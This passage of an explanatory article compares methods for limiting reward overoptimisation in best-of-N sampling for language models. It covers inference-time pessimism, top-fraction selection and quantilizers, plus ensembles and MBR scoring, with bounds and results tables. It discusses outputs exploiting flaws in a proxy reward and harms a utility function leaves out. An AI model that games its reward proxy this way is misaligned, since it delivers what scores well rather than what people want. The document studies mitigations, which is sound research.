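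With β near ε/√C, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower limit up to a constant. In the example above, this takes on the order of 200 draws instead of 54. Once N is large enough, raising it further doesn't weaken the guarantee. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as N grows, but not below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the base model's, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-8,192 second:

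| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism has the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but most of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because it used the best β while best-of-N had to use 8,192 candidates whether or not that was too many. The results show that InferenceTimePessimism protects against an excessive N, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because the tasks all have right-or-wrong answers, a setting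 where their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

### The case for a well-chosen N

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success and error differently. They measure success by the win rate against the base model, and the scorer's error by the share δ of pairs of base-model responses that it puts in the wrong order, with a disagreement about a tie counting as half. Both measures depend only on how responses are ranked, as best-of-N does, whereas the squared error also depends on the scale of the scores.

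Their bound on the win-rate regret of best-of-N is, up to a constant,

N · δ · log(1/δ) + E_M, with M = N / log(1/δ).

Here E_M is the comparator's *excess mass*, the part of its probability that exceeds M times the base model's. If the comparator returns a response 10% of the time and the base model returns it 1% of the time, that response contributes 6 percentage points to E_4 and nothing to E_10.

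The proof replaces the comparator with a capped version that makes no response more than M times as likely as the base model does. This changes the comparator's win rate by at most the excess mass. Rejection sampling from a batch of N responses could imitate the capped comparator. Best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring response in the batch, so it does at least as well by the scorer's ranking. That ranking can differ from the true one, but best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does, so the scorer misorders the selected response and a fresh one at most N·δ of the time.

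Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm that draws responses and scores them. In a simplified version of their argument, the scorer gives every response the same score, but a hidden 1% of responses are better than the rest. The scorer's pairwise error is then just under 1%. A comparator with access to the hidden set can return its members 16% of the time without making any response more than 16 times as likely. An algorithm given only identical scores cannot identify them, so for some choice of the hidden set it returns them at most 1% of the time. Members of the set have a win rate 0.5 higher than other responses, so the regret is at least ½ × (0.16 − 0.01), or 7.5 percentage points. This is about half the product of the ceiling and the error, 16 × 1%.

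Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal for win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but too large an N can still cause overoptimisation.

### Why both results can be true

The two papers prove different things about the same procedure:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | Win rate |
| Measure of scorer error | Squared error | Misordered pairs |
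| Cost of error at N draws | √N · ε | N · δ, times a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can be far from optimal | Optimal up to a logarithm |

Expected reward depends on the size of the true reward, while win rate depends only on how responses rank. In Huang and colleagues' difficult cases, a small set of rare responses has a large effect on expected reward. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has quality 1 and no other exceeds 0.1. A policy that always returns something from the top 1% but never finds the exceptional response still has a win rate above 99%, though its quality is at most a tenth of the best possible. The cases where best-of-N fails on expected reward therefore do little harm to its win rate.

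The disagreement disappears if true rewards are only 0 or 1. Raising the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points then always raises the win rate by 5 points, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. Sriraman and Block's measure is the natural one for a chat assistant that developers judge by preferences. Expected reward is more relevant in a search where one exceptional proof or design is worth more than many good ones, and a low rate of misordered pairs can't guarantee a high expected reward.

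### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose top-fraction selection to remove the risk of an excessive N. It draws N candidates and returns one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. The method comes from maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base model's. The penalty is large enough that exceeding this limit never improves the objective. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses exactly M times their base probability until the total reaches one, which happens at the top 1/M of the base distribution.

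The regret bound is E_M + M·δ + 1/N, up to a constant. N appears only in the last term, so more draws improve the guarantee. With M = 3, the rule works well in the example where the proxy's top 5% of responses are worthless:

| N | True quality, best-of-N | True quality, random from the top third |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Limit of large N | 0 | 0.69 |

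Best-of-N reaches at most 0.62, at N = 4. Choosing from the top third does better because it gives the worthless responses no more weight than the good ones just below them. The worthless responses make up 15% of what this method returns, however many candidates it draws. The example favors equal weighting because all of the worthless responses are at the very top. With an accurate scorer, best-of-N has a higher win rate than choosing from the top third at the same KL divergence.

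The protection against a large N also depends on M. Until N exceeds M, the rule is identical to best-of-N and can get worse in the same way. In this example, with M set to 20 or more, the rule would eventually return only worthless responses. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M still needs tuning and expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where protection against a large N isn't required. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on language models.

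They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than top-fraction selection on win rate. For any factor, however large, there is a problem where its regret with the best β is at least that many times the regret of top-fraction selection with the best M. A variant of the 5% example shows how such a difference can arise. If the proxy reward equals its quantile, InferenceTimePessimism reaches a true quality of about 0.65. Suppose instead that the worthless responses score about 1,000 while the others still score between 0 and 1. Best-of-N and top-fraction selection do as well as before, because the order of the responses hasn't changed. But InferenceTimePessimism weights responses by the size of their scores, and its best setting is now not to select at all, which gives a true quality of 0.45. The corresponding win rates are 73% for the top third, 66% for best-of-4 and 50% for no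 selection. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because the squared error is now so large that the guaranteed bound is too loose to be useful.

### Quantilizers and the cost of unknown harms

Top-fraction selection appeared earlier in work on AI agents. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilizers* in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/M of a model's responses samples from exactly the distribution above.

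Taylor was concerned about harm that the utility function leaves out, such as an agent that makes money on the stock market but causes a crash. Suppose that every action has a hidden, non-negative cost, and that the average cost under the base distribution is c. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its average cost is at most 10c. With the top 1%, the limit is 100c. The bound holds whatever the hidden cost is, and Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same guarantee.

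Best-of-N has the same kind of limit, with N in place of M, but its win rate on the proxy is lower than a quantilizer's at the same ceiling. The best rule therefore depends on how we measure closeness to the base model. Best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate under a limit on KL divergence, InferenceTimePessimism targets the best policy under a penalty on the average likelihood ratio, and a quantilizer is optimal under a ceiling on every likelihood ratio.

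The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* points out that the cost bound assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only do harm. The bound doesn't protect unmeasured benefits, because a ceiling limits only how much an output's probability can rise. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that ceilings multiply over successive selections, as in blockwise best-of-N.

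### Improving the score

The alternative to weaker selection is a score that is harder to exploit. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for being typical. Their rule picks the candidate with the highest

proxy reward + β · (average similarity to the N candidates),

where similarity compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and with a very large β it returns the most central candidate. An isolated response therefore needs a much higher reward to win.

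Adding a KL penalty did no better than ordinary best-of-N in most of the cases tested. For a single chosen response, the penalty is minus the log of its probability, which grows with length and treats "I will" and "I'll" as entirely different. Across 128 responses to one question about Broadway actors, the penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats.

Jinnai and colleagues tested the similarity rule on two sets of dialogue prompts, with up to 128 candidates and three weak proxies whose rank correlation with the judge was 0.32 to 0.40. They report that the rule outperformed best-of-N in a wide range of settings, though the judge was itself a reward model. The rule also has a drawback on hard problems, where the one correct answer may be the least typical.

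Ensembles instead rely on disagreement between scorers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In its experiments, best-of-N showed no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score works best when the models make different mistakes, because it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If three models each independently overrate a random 5% of bad responses, all three overrate only 1 in 8,000 of them.

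SLOP, a method from Wang and colleagues, scores each response with a weighted sum of the log-likelihoods that several language models assign it and any reward scores. The weights are tuned on a small set of examples with known true rewards. They can be negative, so the method can make use of a scorer that is reliably wrong. In a multiple-choice test with an artificial proxy, negative weights improved accuracy when the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time. A version restricted to non-negative weights on the proxy, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially HedgeTune, could only give such a proxy zero weight.

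On GSM8K, they combined four small language models and used 200 problems for tuning. Accuracy on the remaining problems, averaged over batches of 20 to 200 candidates, was as follows:

| Model supplying the candidates | One draw | Best of the best-of-N baselines | SLOP, random pick | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
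| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Always taking the candidate with the highest combined score worked better than picking at random in proportion to the weights. Taking the highest score is ordinary best-of-N with a better score, so softer selection doesn't explain the gain. The advantage over the best baseline was at most 3.4 percentage points and disappeared when the strongest model supplied the candidates. Wang and colleagues describe their experiments as narrow because they covered only question answering and mathematics on small models.

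### What to find out before setting N, λ or M

Some limits on sharpness don't require true rewards. Selection multiplies the probability of any output by at most N or M, so a harmful output stays within its highest acceptable rate if N or M is no larger than that rate divided by the output's base rate. But measuring a base rate of 1 in 100,000 can take several hundred thousand samples.

Within that limit, the best N depends mainly on how true quality changes near the top of the proxy's ranking. To estimate this efficiently, it is better to score many responses with the proxy, obtain true scores for a larger share of the highest-ranked ones, and correct for the uneven sampling. A random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about 10 from the top 1%. Proxy quantiles need to be computed separately for each prompt, since best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

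To set M, a developer needs to know how much of the top of the proxy's ranking is unreliable. If the proxy ranks a share s of responses highest even though they are worthless, and is otherwise exact, the best M is about 1/√(2s), which is about 3 when s is 5% and about 7 when s is 1%. In the 1% case, true quality reaches 0.86 with the best M, compared with 0.81 with the best N.

The best λ depends on both N and the scale of the scores. A smaller N can work better than softer selection, even with the poor proxies where Aminian and colleagues found softer selection most useful. In the 5% example, with the quantile as the reward and very many candidates, the best λ gives a true quality of 0.59, slightly worse than best-of-4.

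Changing the base model, sampling temperature or mix of prompts can make any of these settings wrong, because it can change how quality varies with rank. Small errors in a setting are usually tolerable, since the curve is flat near its peak. In the 5% example, every N from 3 to 6 comes within about 0.02 of the best result. A final check on real outputs needs more data than the tuning might suggest. Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from 65% takes about 1,500 judged answers at each setting, or fewer if both settings use the same prompts.
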